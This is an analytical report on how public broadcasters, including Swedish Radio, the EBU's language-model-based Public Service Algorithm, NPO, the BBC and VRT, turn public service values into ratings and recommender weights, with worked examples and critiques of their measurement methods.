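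The checklist called for news with what the paper terms "radiophonic authenticity", sounds that convey a particular place and the reporter's presence there. Reporters responded by working less from their desks and using sound more creatively. The paper argues that the main effects on the organisation came not from the automatic sorting but from the categories, which made some ways of working more valued than others. If so, Swedish Radio might have achieved much of the change with the checklist while editors still ordered the playlists by hand.

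The study follows one organisation without a comparison group, in years that included a pandemic and a general move towards digital audio, so it can't show how much of the change the ratings caused. But the researchers were there before and after the launch and had no product to promote, which makes their account more credible than the broadcaster's own.

Rolandsson (2023), *Spellistejournalistik* ("Playlist Journalism"), a doctoral thesis based on the same fieldwork, concludes that the line between public service and commercial news work often became blurred. Managers had a distracted digital listener in mind and encouraged journalists to make clips shorter and more to the point, with more appealing background sounds. Swedish Radio still differed from most commercial media, which automate their news pages with data on audience behaviour, because it used its editors' classifications.

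Sound is also an imperfect sign of presence. A reporter who spends a day in a village talking to people and one who stops for five minutes to record a tractor have both reported on location, and their clips may sound equally vivid. Goodhart's law suggests that a newsroom under pressure to raise its score would choose the five-minute stop.

### Ratings as management data

The ratings also gave managers a record of what each newsroom was doing. *Managing Public Service* (2022), an earlier paper from the same research, draws on observations and interviews with managers. The project's outward purpose was to sort news automatically, but as it went on, managers came to treat its data as a kind of capital that could help them understand the organisation, audit its activities and standardise how journalists judged news. By the time Zachrison spoke to the Hamburg Media School, standardisation was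 an official purpose, because 26 local stations "can't have completely different ideas" about what makes a story important.

Carina Tenor studied metrics in Swedish newsrooms, including Swedish Radio. In Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news*, Tenor says that journalists, like nurses and teachers, have professional values that measurable data don't always reflect. Unlike ordinary newsroom metrics, the SR values were designed to express such professional values, but managers can still use them in the same way.

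Swedish Radio's local desks rate their own stories, which makes it hard to compare stations by their scores. If clips from Umeå met 3.5 of the six criteria on average and clips from Malmö met 2, a manager couldn't tell whether Umeå does better journalism or has more generous editors. Zachrison defends local rating on the grounds that the desks know best what matters to their listeners, which should also reduce any bias towards the big cities. That is a good reason to let them decide the order of a local playlist, but a much weaker one for using their ratings to compare stations. If head office questioned stations about low averages, editors would have a reason to mark more criteria as met.

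In 2020, Swedish Radio's editors were too timid in scoring the news. They rated most stories "standard", which gave the algorithm little basis for ranking them. If every clip had identical ratings, the playlist would show the newest first.

Swedish Radio states in its 2025 report that some values are hard to express in numbers, and that it must avoid measures that create incentives in conflict with its other duties. One inexpensive safeguard would be to have editors at another station rate a sample of clips without seeing the original ratings. If Malmö's editors also gave Umeå's clips 3.5, the difference between the stations would probably be real.

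### A language model as the rater

Swedish Radio also helped start a European project in which a machine does most of the rating. The project, the Public Service Algorithm, came from a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions, according to *Innovation in Digital News*, a presentation for the EBU (Jiménez and López Garrido, 2024). It was built for A European Perspective, an exchange through which public broadcasters translate and republish one another's news. According to Papadopoulos (2026), the exchange has 22 organisations and partners in 18 countries, with over 3,000 stories a day, far more than its editors could read.

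A large language model scores each article from 0 to 5 on four values: diversity, in-depth analysis, cross-border relevance and a forward-looking approach. According to the presentation, the algorithm would be based on the six values that the EBU's members adopted in 2012, but only diversity appears by name among the four.

Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, set out a checklist for each value, with one point per item. For diversity, an article gets a point for focusing on:

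- an ethnic or linguistic minority
- a disadvantaged age group or a disability
- a gender or sexual minority

An article gets another point for including personal testimony, and a fifth for explaining how a group is vulnerable or how an issue affects an under-reported community. An excellent article about Sami reindeer herders could therefore score only 3, unless it was also about, for example, elderly or gay herders. This is an odd way to measure diversity, because it rewards articles that cover several groups at once over those that cover one well.

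The health centre story would also get 3 for diversity because it includes elderly patients, their testimony and an explanation of what they would lose. The reporter's drive north would add at most one point, under cross-border relevance, which includes an item for original reporting. The model scores that item mainly by whether the article carries a journalist's name instead of a news agency's. Swedish Radio's editors can give credit for how a story was made because they know how it was made, while a language model is given only the text.

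### Thirty articles, 27 editors and eight models

Mel and Noir tested the method on 30 randomly chosen articles, all translated into English. They recruited 30 experienced editors from the participating broadcasters, but only 27 took part, and many didn't rate every article. Eight language models scored the same articles. The paper mentions over 4,000 human ratings, but 27 editors rating 30 articles on four values could produce at most 3,240.

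For the two best models, four of the five highest-ranked articles were also in the editors' top five. (The paper gives this as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) The three weakest models each matched two. A random choice would match fewer than one on average, so the best models captured some of the editors' judgment. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, 30 articles are too few to show how well the method would work on thousands a day.

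The editors also disagreed with one another, which matters for Swedish Radio too. Mel and Noir measured the reliability of the editors' average rating on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the variation comes from real differences between articles. An average over many people is much steadier than one person's rating. If the average of k editors has a reliability of R, the reliability of a single editor is:

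R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

The paper doesn't state k, so the last column below assumes that 15 editors contributed to each average.

| Value | Reliability of the average | Reliability of one editor, if k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Cross-border relevance | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Diversity | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Forward-looking | 0.75 | 0.16 |

On that assumption, about four fifths of the variation in a single editor's diversity ratings would come from the editor or from chance. One editor in the study gave an average diversity rating of 0.18 and another gave 3.2, though they may not have rated exactly the same articles. At Swedish Radio, one duty editor rates each clip. Its editors probably agree more than the European panel did, since they work for one organisation, rate stories every day, and answer some simple factual questions, such as whether the reporter was on location.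 Their answers about whether the storytelling is "compelling" depend much more on taste.

### What editors can correct

In the European system, the model writes its reasons before it gives a score. Editors can read the reasons and change the score, and their corrections help improve the system, according to *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, an explanation on the project's public news site, YEP News. The site has been testing the scores to preselect articles for its page.

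Checking the reasons for a score works well for articles that rank too high, because an editor who sees a point for expert analysis can look for the expert. It works badly for articles that rank too low, because editors are unlikely to open an article wrongly scored 0 among thousands of others. In the test, the models often scored articles lower on diversity than the editors did. Mel and Noir suspect that the models missed signs of diversity that the text didn't spell out. Articles about the overlooked communities that the diversity score is supposed to promote are therefore the most at risk of disappearing. Editors could catch some of these errors by reading a random sample of low-scoring articles every week.

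Mel and Noir plan to add readers' responses to the scored articles, which would bring in the audience for the first time. The easiest measure would be views, which the EBU's presentation uses to illustrate the exchange's benefits. Its example is a Swedish Radio story that had 440 views at home and another 2,979 when five other broadcasters republished it.

### From a good story to a listener

The health centre clip would start with 25 points however many people played it. It might also top the playlist in its own county without anyone in Stockholm hearing it. Finding out what a story did for its listeners requires asking them. The Dutch broadcaster NPO goes further and lets viewers set its public value scores.

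Swedish Radio already asks a relevant question in its surveys. In 2025, 67% of its weekly listeners agreed that they heard content about their own and other people's everyday lives, compared with 68% in 2024. Like ZDF's question about the household charge, this one combines two things, listeners' own lives and other people's. The results leave out people who rarely listen, some of whom may stay away because they never hear anyone like themselves. The question also covers all of Swedish Radio's output, from news to music.

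Even so, the broadcaster could use it to test the SR values. It could split the question in two, put both parts to a sample of all residents in each county, and compare counties where local reporting from neglected areas had increased a lot with those where it had hardly changed. If residents' answers improved more in the first group, that would be evidence that the ratings reflect something people notice. The comparison would need an independent count of where reporters had been, because otherwise a county could appear to have improved only because its editors had started giving higher ratings.

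## The Dutch broadcaster NPO's public value scores, set by viewers

NPO, the organisation that oversees public broadcasting in the Netherlands, asks members of the public how valuable its programmes are and uses the answers to help rank them on its streaming platform, NPO Start. At Swedish Radio, editors give such ratings, while ZDF uses its viewer surveys to judge programmes but not to rank them. NPO began with commercial measures. In 2017, van Es found that it judged its pilot algorithms by the number of streams started and the average audience per minute.

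### From a poll to a score

Researchers have described NPO's system at three points in its history, and their accounts differ. For *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten studied it around 2019, while NPO was redesigning its recommender. They attended design meetings, interviewed staff and users, and read project documents. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which is a British research institute that studies data and AI, drew on interviews with NPO staff in 2021 for its report *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022). The most recent description, in Meese and Herbertson's *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025), is short.

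| | Harbers and colleagues, around 2019 | Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021 | Meese and Herbertson, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Users | A panel of 1,500 experts and ordinary citizens | Thousands of audience members a day, through a mobile app |
| What they rate | Eight values | Public value, including the diversity of people and viewpoints, as one score from 1 to 100 | The public value of what they have watched |
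| What the ratings do | Form one of five factors in the algorithm | Count alongside engagement in one section of NPO Start | Act as a weight in the recommender |

The other four factors in 2019 were novelty, clickthrough rate, personalisation and the fraction of a programme that people watched. NPO may have changed its method between these dates, or it may run more than one panel.

None of the three accounts gives the wording of the questions, the number of people who rate each programme, how NPO recruits them, or the formula that turns answers into a score and the score into a place on the page. A viewer who answers the poll would therefore struggle to find out how much the answer counts. NPO has explained more to other broadcasters. Van de Velde's *Public Service Metrics* (2019), presented at an EBU workshop, covered its goals, trade-offs and quality control. Two NPO engineers described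 the current system in a 2024 talk, EBU's *Personalization as a public service*, but only EBU members can see the slides.

In NPO's review of 2023, television programmes scored an average of 8.2 for public value and 8.7 for quality, and 75% of viewers thought that NPO had an impact. NPO's *Kwartaalblik Publieke Omroep* (2025) reports 8.2, 8.6 and 75% for the same measures. These stable figures are reassuring for a broadcaster facing cuts, but they don't show which programmes the public values more than others, and a recommender depends on those differences.

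### What the weight does to a page

Suppose NPO combined its predictions and its public value scores in the simplest possible way, as a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × predicted interest + w × public value

Here w is the weight of public value, between 0 and 1. The table shows four invented programmes on Ana's page, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Programme | Predicted interest | Public value | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.6 |
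|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime drama | 90 | 55 | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Quiz | 80 | 50 | 80 | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Documentary about care homes | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Political debate | 40 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

With a weight of 0.2, every score changes but the order stays the same, so Ana sees the same page she would have seen without the poll. At 0.4, the documentary ranks above the quiz. At 0.6, the documentary and the debate come first, and the programmes she is most likely to watch are at the bottom.

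NPO found this trade-off in its own experiments. Arno van Rijswijk, its head of data and personalisation, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that when public value had too much weight, a far smaller share of people watched what the system recommended than with collaborative filtering alone. NPO therefore chose what the institute calls a "low ratio" of public value to engagement. The institute gives no figures for the ratio or the drop in viewing. The scores then affected only one section of NPO Start. By 2024, according to the EBU, the whole homepage was automated and combined personalisation with public values, but the announcement doesn't include the weight given to those values.

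Even an outsider who knew the weight could not work out how much influence viewers have, because that also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the example, the documentary overtakes the quiz once w passes 0.36. If viewers had scored the quiz at 78 and the documentary at 86, w would have to pass 0.71. Scores that cluster around an average of 8.2 out of 10 could easily be that close together. NPO could solve this by ranking programmes by public value and using the ranks, which are evenly spaced, instead of the raw scores.

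### Each user's average

In 2021 NPO also used the scores to evaluate its recommender. It calculated the average public value of everything each user had watched, and aimed for every user's average to rise over time. This measures what people watch, not only what the platform shows them.

However, an average can rise for the wrong reasons. Suppose Ben watches three quizzes with a score of 50 and two documentaries with a score of 90, so his average is 66. If he gives up the quizzes, his average rises to 90, although he has watched nothing new and spends less time with NPO. Carla watches only the two documentaries, so her average starts at 90. If she also watches and enjoys the crime drama, her average falls to 78. Counting the highly rated programmes each person watches would avoid both problems, since Ben and Carla would each have two before and after these changes.

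The score is also the panel's opinion of the programme, so Ben's average would still be 90 if he found both documentaries dull and learned nothing from them.

### Why "pluriformity" was hard to program

In the meetings that Harbers and colleagues attended, staff named four values for the new recommender: pluriformity, accuracy, privacy and transparency. They wanted accuracy because too many irrelevant recommendations would make users lose interest. To protect privacy, they agreed to use only viewing behaviour and not to collect age, gender or ethnicity. Like the Manifesto's privacy aims, this makes it harder to check how well the system serves minorities. Transparency meant telling users where their recommendations came from.

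Pluriformity, the presence of many different groups and outlooks, took up most of the discussion. Dutch broadcasting grew out of a society divided into separate religious and political communities, and it aimed at pluriformity from the start, as Visser notes in a master's thesis on pluriform recommendations. Public programmes still come from separate broadcasters, each with its own social, cultural or religious identity.

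But nobody could turn "pluriformity" into code. The developers didn't know how to, and thought it was someone else's responsibility. Their colleagues knew little about programming and couldn't picture what the developers needed from them. Most of the users interviewed had never heard the term or knew it only vaguely. The existing algorithm included pluriformity as one of the eight values that viewers rated. If the five factors counted equally, and the eight values did too, it would have determined 2.5% of the score.

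Polling viewers produces a pluriformity score even if the staff never define the term. The score is flawed because viewers rate one programme at a time, while pluriformity is a property of a collection of programmes. A talk show with only orthodox Protestant guests might get a low rating for pluriformity, yet removing it would make the catalogue less pluriform.

In a later case study in *Responsible AI in Practice*, Harbers, Hajri and Stembert (2024) worked with a large Dutch public media organisation, which they don't name, to design four prototype recommenders based on the four models of democracy that Helberger described. Each prototype personalised some features of a programme and deliberately varied others. For example, a viewer who mostly watches a Christian broadcaster would get more of its programmes under the liberal prototype, and programmes from broadcasters with other outlooks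 under the deliberative one.

The researchers showed the prototypes to six developers, content curators and innovation staff, who praised them but avoided choosing between them. Instead, they talked about the shortage of money, time and data, unclear responsibilities and procedures, or other complications. Their caution is understandable, because they lacked the authority to decide.

According to Evaluatiecommissie NPO's *Focus op de kernwaarden*, an official evaluation from May 2026, Dutch public broadcasting has no explicit strategy for its core values, which include quality, independence and accessibility. The evaluation also found that the values set out in law are not applied consistently in management or reflected enough in the performance agreements between NPO and the minister. NPO and all its broadcasters except ON! replied that they recognised the findings.

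### The Public Method

NPO's average of 8.2 treats every programme alike, although news bulletins, quizzes and investigations have different purposes. *The Public Method*, an article about a project by NPO and its partner Sjoege, makes the same criticism of audience data in journalism. When editors judge all their titles by reach, viewing time and loyalty, the titles end up competing with one another, even within NPO.

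The method asks editors to judge a title by the function it sets out to serve, and gives them a diagram with two rings. The inner ring contains four needs of individuals:

- **Know**: to keep up with events and be able to talk about them
- **Understand**: to grasp the context and form an opinion
- **Feel**: to feel part of society and connected to others
- **Act**: to do something useful with the information

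The outer ring contains the needs of society as a whole. One of them is discovery, which means making information accessible, including facts that someone has tried to hide. An investigative programme could therefore succeed at discovery with a small audience if the information reached people who could act on it. NPO reports that its investigative journalism led to 278 questions in parliament in 2023. The number of parliamentary questions suits an investigative programme but would be a poor target for a children's news bulletin.

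Including "feel" matters for cultural citizenship because few newsroom metrics would capture whether a programme made someone feel part of the country. The method also allows qualitative evidence, such as whether unheard voices had space or whether a debate was a good one. But it largely returns the judgement to editors, who could pick a function their programme already serves well. Requiring them to name the function before broadcast, as ZDF's Format-Compass does, would limit this, as would asking viewers whether they agree with the choice.

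### Civic ground truth

Meese and Herbertson want to build on NPO's model in Australia, for news. "Ground truth" is an engineering term for the labels that a model learns from and treats as correct. Here the labels would be the public's judgements of how important a story is to society. The method has five steps:

1. Collect every article that a popular commercial news site publishes in one month.
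2. Use software to describe each article by its headline: how famous the people in it are, measured by Wikipedia page views, how emotional and surprising the wording is, and how much it resembles clickbait.
3. Group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
4. Ask a nationally representative panel to rate the sampled stories for personal interest and public interest, with each person rating a few.
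5. Train a model on the ratings, so that it can predict scores for unrated stories, and use the scores to re-rank the feed.

Representative sampling is the main improvement over NPO's scores, which come from people who have already chosen to watch the programme. However, respondents in a representative sample may know much less about what they are rating. The dataset contains headlines, images, authors' names and dates, but no article text, so respondents would presumably have to judge an investigation by its headline.

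Predicting the scores may be even harder. For example, the headlines "Council approves new dam inspection rules" and "Council approves new logo" both have a neutral tone and ordinary wording, and neither mentions a celebrity. A model using these features would give them similar scores, although most people would say that the dam matters far more. The model would most likely learn only to tell celebrity gossip from everything else. Meese and Herbertson chose features that anyone can collect, so that the method would work with future datasets. Adding the topic as a feature would be an easy improvement.

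Much of this work was still planned when Meese and Herbertson presented it at a workshop in September 2025. The questionnaire and the set of articles were nearly ready, but the survey had not begun. The paper therefore has no evidence that the model can predict ratings or that anyone would prefer the re-ranked feed.

### The people who watched are not the public

According to Meese and Herbertson, NPO's raters score programmes they have watched. They know the programmes, but they also chose them, so their scores are weak evidence of what non-viewers think. *The Public Method* reports that more than 60% of Dutch adults identify as news avoiders. If those people rarely watch current affairs, they rarely rate it, and the scores can't reflect whatever put them off.

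Small programmes also get few ratings, which makes their scores imprecise. If 3,000 people answer on a given day and 0.5% of them watched a certain documentary, it gets 15 ratings. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, more than enough to change the order of programmes on a page. NPO could combine ratings from several weeks, but new programmes would then have to wait for a reliable score.

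The choice of sample also matters more as streaming grows. NPO reports that weekly viewing time on NPO Start rose by 23% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the score of 8.2 published for 2023 is an average for television programmes. Someone who picks a documentary from a streaming page may judge it differently from someone who left the television on after the news.

Proponents respond by proposing to survey a representative sample of the population. This solves the problem of who answers, but it can make things worse for minority programmes.

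### Majorities and minority programmes

Suppose a Frisian documentary gets an average rating of 90 from Frisian speakers, who make up 5% of a population, and 50 from everyone else. A representative survey would give it a score of 52 (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 50). If NPO polled only people who had watched it, 60% of the sample might be Frisian speakers, and the rest might be other viewers who chose the film and rated it 80 on average. The score would then be 86. People's opinions of the film are the same in both cases, so whether the recommender promotes it depends on who is polled.

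A poll of viewers, though biased, tends to protect programmes with small, devoted audiences. A survey of the whole population is fairer to the majority, whose money also pays for the programmes, but it could lead the recommender to disadvantage the groups that cultural citizenship is supposed to include.

Meese and Herbertson reply that their approach doesn't have to produce a single score. The survey would identify people's civic orientations, from those who follow particular issues to those who have disengaged from the news. The recommender could then use several sets of scores, so that majority opinion or experts don't override minority viewpoints. This would protect minorities' own pages. In the example, Frisian speakers would get recommendations based on a score of 90 and everyone else on a score of 50. Frisian speakers would then have recognition, but not the common experience that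 Born also considers necessary.

A better rule would give extra weight, on everyone's page, to the ratings that members of a minority give to programmes about them. They are the best judges of whether a programme portrays them with dignity. Someone would have to decide which programmes qualify, and minority members would disagree among themselves, but a broadcaster can at least ask them. AI4Media's *Factsheet Industry workshop* (2023) reports that participants suggested involving audiences before any ratings begin, through focus groups that concentrate on marginalised people and help set the recommender's goals.

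NPO already collects something similar for its broadcasts. Its performance agreements for 2022 to 2026, listed in an annex to its 2025 review, require it to report every year what the public thinks of how its radio and television reflect women, people with a bicultural background and disabled people. As with ZDF's surveys, NPO would need to publish those groups' answers separately.

### Worthy answers

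In NPO's experience, viewers avoided a page with too much highly rated content. Social desirability bias could explain this, since people may call a programme valuable because they think they ought to. But the ratings could also be sincere, because people may value a programme as citizens without wanting to watch it as consumers. A single score for public value doesn't show which explanation is correct.

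Researchers have tried to separate what people value from what they want to watch. *Measuring the welfare effects of public television* (Poort and Baarsma, 2016) estimates the benefits of public television from what Dutch viewers watched and what they said they valued. Visser compared the programme lists respondents made for themselves with those they made on NPO's behalf. The Australian survey would ask separately about personal and public interest, so a respondent could rate a story as both important for society and boring.

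Meese and Herbertson accept that they can't avoid the bias, and add that it may help, since they want people to answer as citizens. This reasoning holds as long as the score is presented only as a measure of what people think a broadcaster ought to offer, because a respondent who rates a programme highly out of duty is still expressing a view about what deserves a place in public life.

The reply is weaker when people have no real opinion and copy common ideas of what is respectable. They might then give a bad documentary a high score because it is serious. Meese and Herbertson also plan to give respondents a short description of the public interest before they answer, which could steer the ratings further. They could measure this effect by randomly giving half of the respondents a different description, or none. If both halves rated the dam story above the logo story, the description alone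 would not explain the ranking.

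## The BBC's attempts to measure public value

The idea of judging broadcasters by their public value came largely from the BBC, but the BBC has no equivalent of NPO's public value score for its recommenders. It relies on its editors' judgement before a recommender goes live and counts clicks afterwards. The staff who build the recommenders say that the BBC's values don't give them a number for an algorithm to maximise.

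### Four measures and three kinds of value

In 2004, as the renewal of its Royal Charter approached, the BBC adopted public value as the standard for judging its services. The Charter sets the BBC's mission and how it is governed and funded. According to *The Application of Public Value in the BBC*, the BBC needed the idea to defend its legitimacy. Its share of television viewing was falling, and there were doubts about the quality of its programmes, the public's willingness to pay a rising licence fee, and the effect of a well-funded public broadcaster on its competitors.

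The framework had four measures:

- **Reach**: how many people use a service
- **Quality**: how good the audience thinks it is
- **Impact**: how far it serves the BBC's public purposes
- **Value for money**: what it costs in relation to its use

Measuring value for money can work against minority programmes. Suppose an English-language drama costs £900,000 and people watch it for 6 million hours, while a Gaelic documentary costs £60,000 and gets 40,000 hours. The drama costs 15p per hour of viewing and the documentary £1.50. Reach also favours the drama. Only a good measure of impact could show what the documentary does for Gaelic speakers, but impact is the hardest of the four criteria to put into numbers.

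In a 2020 report on the BBC, the economist Mariana Mazzucato and colleagues at University College London asked who gains from public value. They separated value to individuals, to society and to industry. ZDF's Compass also distinguishes the individual from society. The three kinds differ a great deal in how much evidence a broadcaster has about them:

| Kind of value | Who gains | Evidence that is easy to get |
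|---|---|---|
| Individual | People who watch or listen | Usage records, ratings of programmes |
| Industry | Producers, performers and suppliers | Spending, contracts, jobs |
| Societal | Everyone, including people who never use the BBC | Mostly opinion surveys |

Societal value is harder to establish because there is no good comparison group. Researchers can compare people who watched a programme with people who didn't. But if the BBC makes British politics better informed, people who never watch it benefit too, and nobody can observe the same country without a BBC.

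The British Academy's *The Future of the BBC* warns against leaving this kind of value out, because a BBC that made only what economists narrowly define as a "public good" would end up with programmes for people who already have most of society's "cultural capital". *What is the Public Value of Public Service Broadcasting?*, a 2022 study by Stuart Allan and Tom Chivers of Cardiff University published by the Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre, proposes measuring six kinds of value: social, cultural, economic, industrial, representational and civic. Representation is central to cultural citizenship, but someone still has to work out how to measure it.

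### Editors as the measure

Engineers train a recommender to maximise a number, called its objective, and clicks provide one automatically. The BBC's Charter calls for impartial, high-quality and distinctive output, and its editorial guidelines add fairness, accuracy and many other standards. These standards don't specify whether a list of recommendations that is slightly more distinctive but slightly less balanced is an improvement.

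In 2018, the BBC researchers Fields, Jones and Cowlishaw listed ten open questions in a position paper, *The Case for Public Service Recommender Algorithms*. These included which metrics to use, how much accuracy a broadcaster should give up for diversity, and how to study effects that build up over time. They also discussed four measures of success suggested by the media scholar James Bennett. One of these, how well a broadcaster connects diverse audiences to shared content, is close to Born's idea of common experience. But they acknowledged that the suggestions weren't specific enough to implement.

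From around 2019, a BBC team built a recommender for news articles. The Ada Lovelace Institute followed the project. Partway through an article, readers saw a box headed "You might be interested in" with four other articles. To choose them, the software gave each word a weight, which was high if the article used the word often and other articles rarely did. In a report on floods in Carlisle, "Carlisle" and "floods" would have high weights and "said" a weight near zero. The system then looked for articles with similar weights and editorial tags. BBC News wanted a method that was easy to explain, partly because it is more cautious than other parts of the BBC.

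The team first tested prototypes on stored data with six measures. Two measured prediction, for example by checking whether a list included an article the reader had opened within 30 minutes. The other four measured diversity within a list, variety across all lists, novelty and recency. Editors sometimes disliked a prototype that had scored higher. They asked for more "depth" or "breadth", and the data scientists had to work out what they meant.

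The BBC team made the editors' opinion the main test. Editors graded each list as unacceptable, inappropriate, satisfactory or appropriate, and explained their grades. They agreed in advance that no list could be unacceptable and that at most 10% could be inappropriate. Editors signed off the system by May 2020 and then checked the live version every week.

This became a general procedure at the BBC. Editors assemble articles that are likely to cause trouble, such as reports on court cases, politics or distressing events, and rate the results in an internal web tool. Data scientists then adjust the algorithm or add rules, and the editors rate the new results. A recommender goes live only after it has met the quality threshold for a set number of weeks.

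### How much a sample of lists can show

Checking a sample can't prove that a system meets the target of "no unacceptable lists". If editors check 300 lists and find nothing unacceptable, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. On a site that shows a million lists a day, that would be 10,000 unacceptable lists. The real rate would probably be lower, because the editors deliberately test difficult articles, but this also means the test can't estimate the rate for ordinary ones. Personalisation makes the problem worse, since every user then has a different list.

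Editors who look at one list at a time can also miss patterns across lists. Every box of four articles might be appropriate even if none of the thousands of boxes contains a story from Northern Ireland. A simple count would reveal this. The Ada Lovelace Institute sees subjective ratings as the most promising approach but notes the same limitation.

Within those limits, editors' judgements are a better guide to the BBC's remit than clicks. Editors can recognise a misleading combination of stories or a legal risk that no engagement metric would detect. But they assess what readers are exposed to, not how it affects them.

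### BBC Sounds and the return to clicks

BBC Sounds, the BBC's audio app, first used a recommender from an outside company. The BBC wanted to understand and control the system, so it built its own, which bases its recommendations on the content of programmes and the listening habits of similar users. Thirty staff members under 35 compared two sets of nine recommendations without knowing which system had made them. They could choose one set, both or neither, and over 60% preferred the BBC's.

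That means at least 19 people. If the other 11 all preferred the old system, the result would be fairly weak evidence, since 30 tosses of a coin produce 19 or more heads about one time in ten. The evidence would be much stronger if most of the 11 had no preference. In any case, people who work for the BBC aren't typical listeners.

The BBC then ran A/B tests for engagement. Interactions with the "Recommended for You" row rose by 59%, and by 103% among people under 35. The product team's main target was to reach 900,000 people under 35 by March 2022. Reaching a neglected age group is a legitimate part of universality, but the number of interactions doesn't measure how many people used the row. If 5,000 young listeners used it twice a week instead of once, interactions would double without any new listeners. Some of the increase may also have come from people who would otherwise have found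 the same programmes elsewhere in the app.

Channel 4's experience shows that staff opinion and audience behaviour can differ. In 2016 it asked staff to compare two systems' recommendations side by side and choose the ones that best expressed the channel's values. A later A/B test of Channel 4's new recommender found no significant effect. Greg Detre, the channel's former chief data scientist, thought that the existing system was already reasonable and that technical constraints had left few algorithms to choose from.

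About two years after the institute's interviews, clickthrough rate was still the BBC's default measure for live recommenders. Product managers knew that it covers only a single visit and may reward a system for showing people what they would have found anyway. They considered measuring whether a recommendation makes people more likely to return, but that would interest a commercial service too. They also said they had no good solution for universality.

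The team did make progress on popularity bias. One of its personalised recommenders uses a correction called inverse propensity scoring, which gives a click more weight if the old system had rarely shown the programme. Suppose the old system showed a hit to 90% of users and a documentary to 5%. A click on the hit then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one on the documentary as 1/0.05, or 20. Without the correction, the new system would learn that people dislike documentaries when they had rarely been shown any. The weights can make the results unstable, because five accidental clicks on the documentary would count as much as 90 clicks on the hit.

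The BBC also prefers to judge diversity across a whole page instead of within each row. This is sensible, because a row of similar crime dramas does no harm if the next rows offer documentaries and news. ARD's test, by contrast, scored a single list.

### What evaluation lacked

The Ada Lovelace Institute, with the BBC as a research partner, interviewed 11 BBC staff and representatives of six other European broadcasters. Its report describes the BBC's systems in the summer and autumn of 2021. The institute found that entertainment teams could state their goals fairly clearly, partly because they could borrow methods from commercial services. News teams, whose goals were less like those of commercial services, had fewer methods to borrow.

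Public value is hard to measure partly because several steps separate the Charter from a recommender's code. The Charter's purposes inform the BBC's annual plan, the plan shapes each product's goals, and engineers turn those goals into objectives for a recommender. At BBC Sounds, this process produced four goals: a larger audience, a broader one, more regular users, and easier discovery of new audio. None of these covers what listeners learn or whether they recognise themselves in the programmes. The institute proposes writing down how each level serves the one above it, and accepting that one recommender needn't achieve everything.

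It also found that broadcasters measured diversity without saying clearly which kind they wanted. Most counted the number of different items or categories, and few measured whose views or communities appeared. Interviewees blamed poor descriptions of programmes and often assumed that representation was a matter for commissioning. But commissioning programmes about a minority doesn't ensure that a recommender shows them to people outside it.

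Evaluations also lasted only days or weeks, whereas a change in someone's knowledge or sense of belonging may take years. The BBC could extend them by keeping a small random group of users on the old system for a year. The institute suggests a paid, representative panel whose members would review some of their recommendations from the past month and return at regular intervals. They could say which programmes they were glad to have found and whether they felt the same months later. This would still depend on people's own accounts, but it would give the BBC information about them that it can't get from clicks or editors' grades.

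The public had little say in what the systems were for. Staff at several broadcasters were sure that audiences wanted personalisation, but offered little evidence. The institute wants members of the public to help set the objectives and to be free to say that a recommender isn't the right tool. By the time a broadcaster runs an A/B test, it has already paid for the system, so it mostly uses the test to decide whether to keep the system.

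### Why the BBC and VRT count different things

The BBC chose its measures without any specific legal requirement, while VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires its taste-broadening algorithm. *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) compared the two broadcasters using policy documents and interviews with eight people at each in 2024.

| | BBC | VRT |
|---|---|---|
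| Specific rule for the algorithm | None | It must broaden users' tastes |
| Main public service check | Editors' rules and approval | Taste score, plus editors' choices |
| Outside review of the algorithm | None | The Flemish media regulator |
| Revenue | €6.5 billion | €0.5 billion |

The BBC's chief product officer described a public service algorithm as a trade-off between "growth and breadth", with growth first. In this view, the system should learn what people like, show them that the BBC has value for them, and only then introduce them to other things. The BBC sounds more ambitious in its published strategy, where it promises algorithms that won't simply give people more of what they already watch.

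Several interviewees argued that universality justifies growth because the BBC has to serve everyone. This argument is reasonable for people who hardly use the BBC, but it leaves out the part of universality that concerns shared experiences. It also doesn't include a point at which the BBC has grown enough to start pursuing breadth. According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's media regulator, 26% of viewers turn to Netflix first when looking for something to watch, and 25% turn to the BBC. With competition this close, the BBC could postpone breadth indefinitely.

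The BBC builds public service values into its algorithms mainly through what its staff call business rules. Under one such rule, the system shows material on suicide or eating disorders only when it is highly relevant. Iordache and colleagues note that editors can use the same kind of rule to promote either diverse programmes or popular ones. The rules are therefore evidence that the BBC has control over its recommenders, but not of how it uses that control. Editors also still choose much of iPlayer's homepage themselves.

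VRT's contract set a measurable requirement for breadth. The regulator reported that the taste score doubled between September and December 2022 among users whose score was low when the streaming service VRT MAX launched. It said editors' choices had also contributed to the rise. However, some of the rise may come from how the score works.

The score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly someone's viewing is spread over six categories. If VRT scales it in the usual way, the formula is:

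score = −100 × (p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆) / ln 6

Here p₁ to p₆ are the shares of viewing in each category, and empty categories count as zero. Someone who has watched one drama scores 0. After two more dramas and a documentary, the shares are 75% drama and 25% documentary, and the score is 31. New users therefore tend to gain points as they watch more, whatever the algorithm does. People selected for unusually low scores also tend to move back towards their normal behaviour. VRT could remove both effects by randomly turning off taste-broadening for some users and comparing the two groups.

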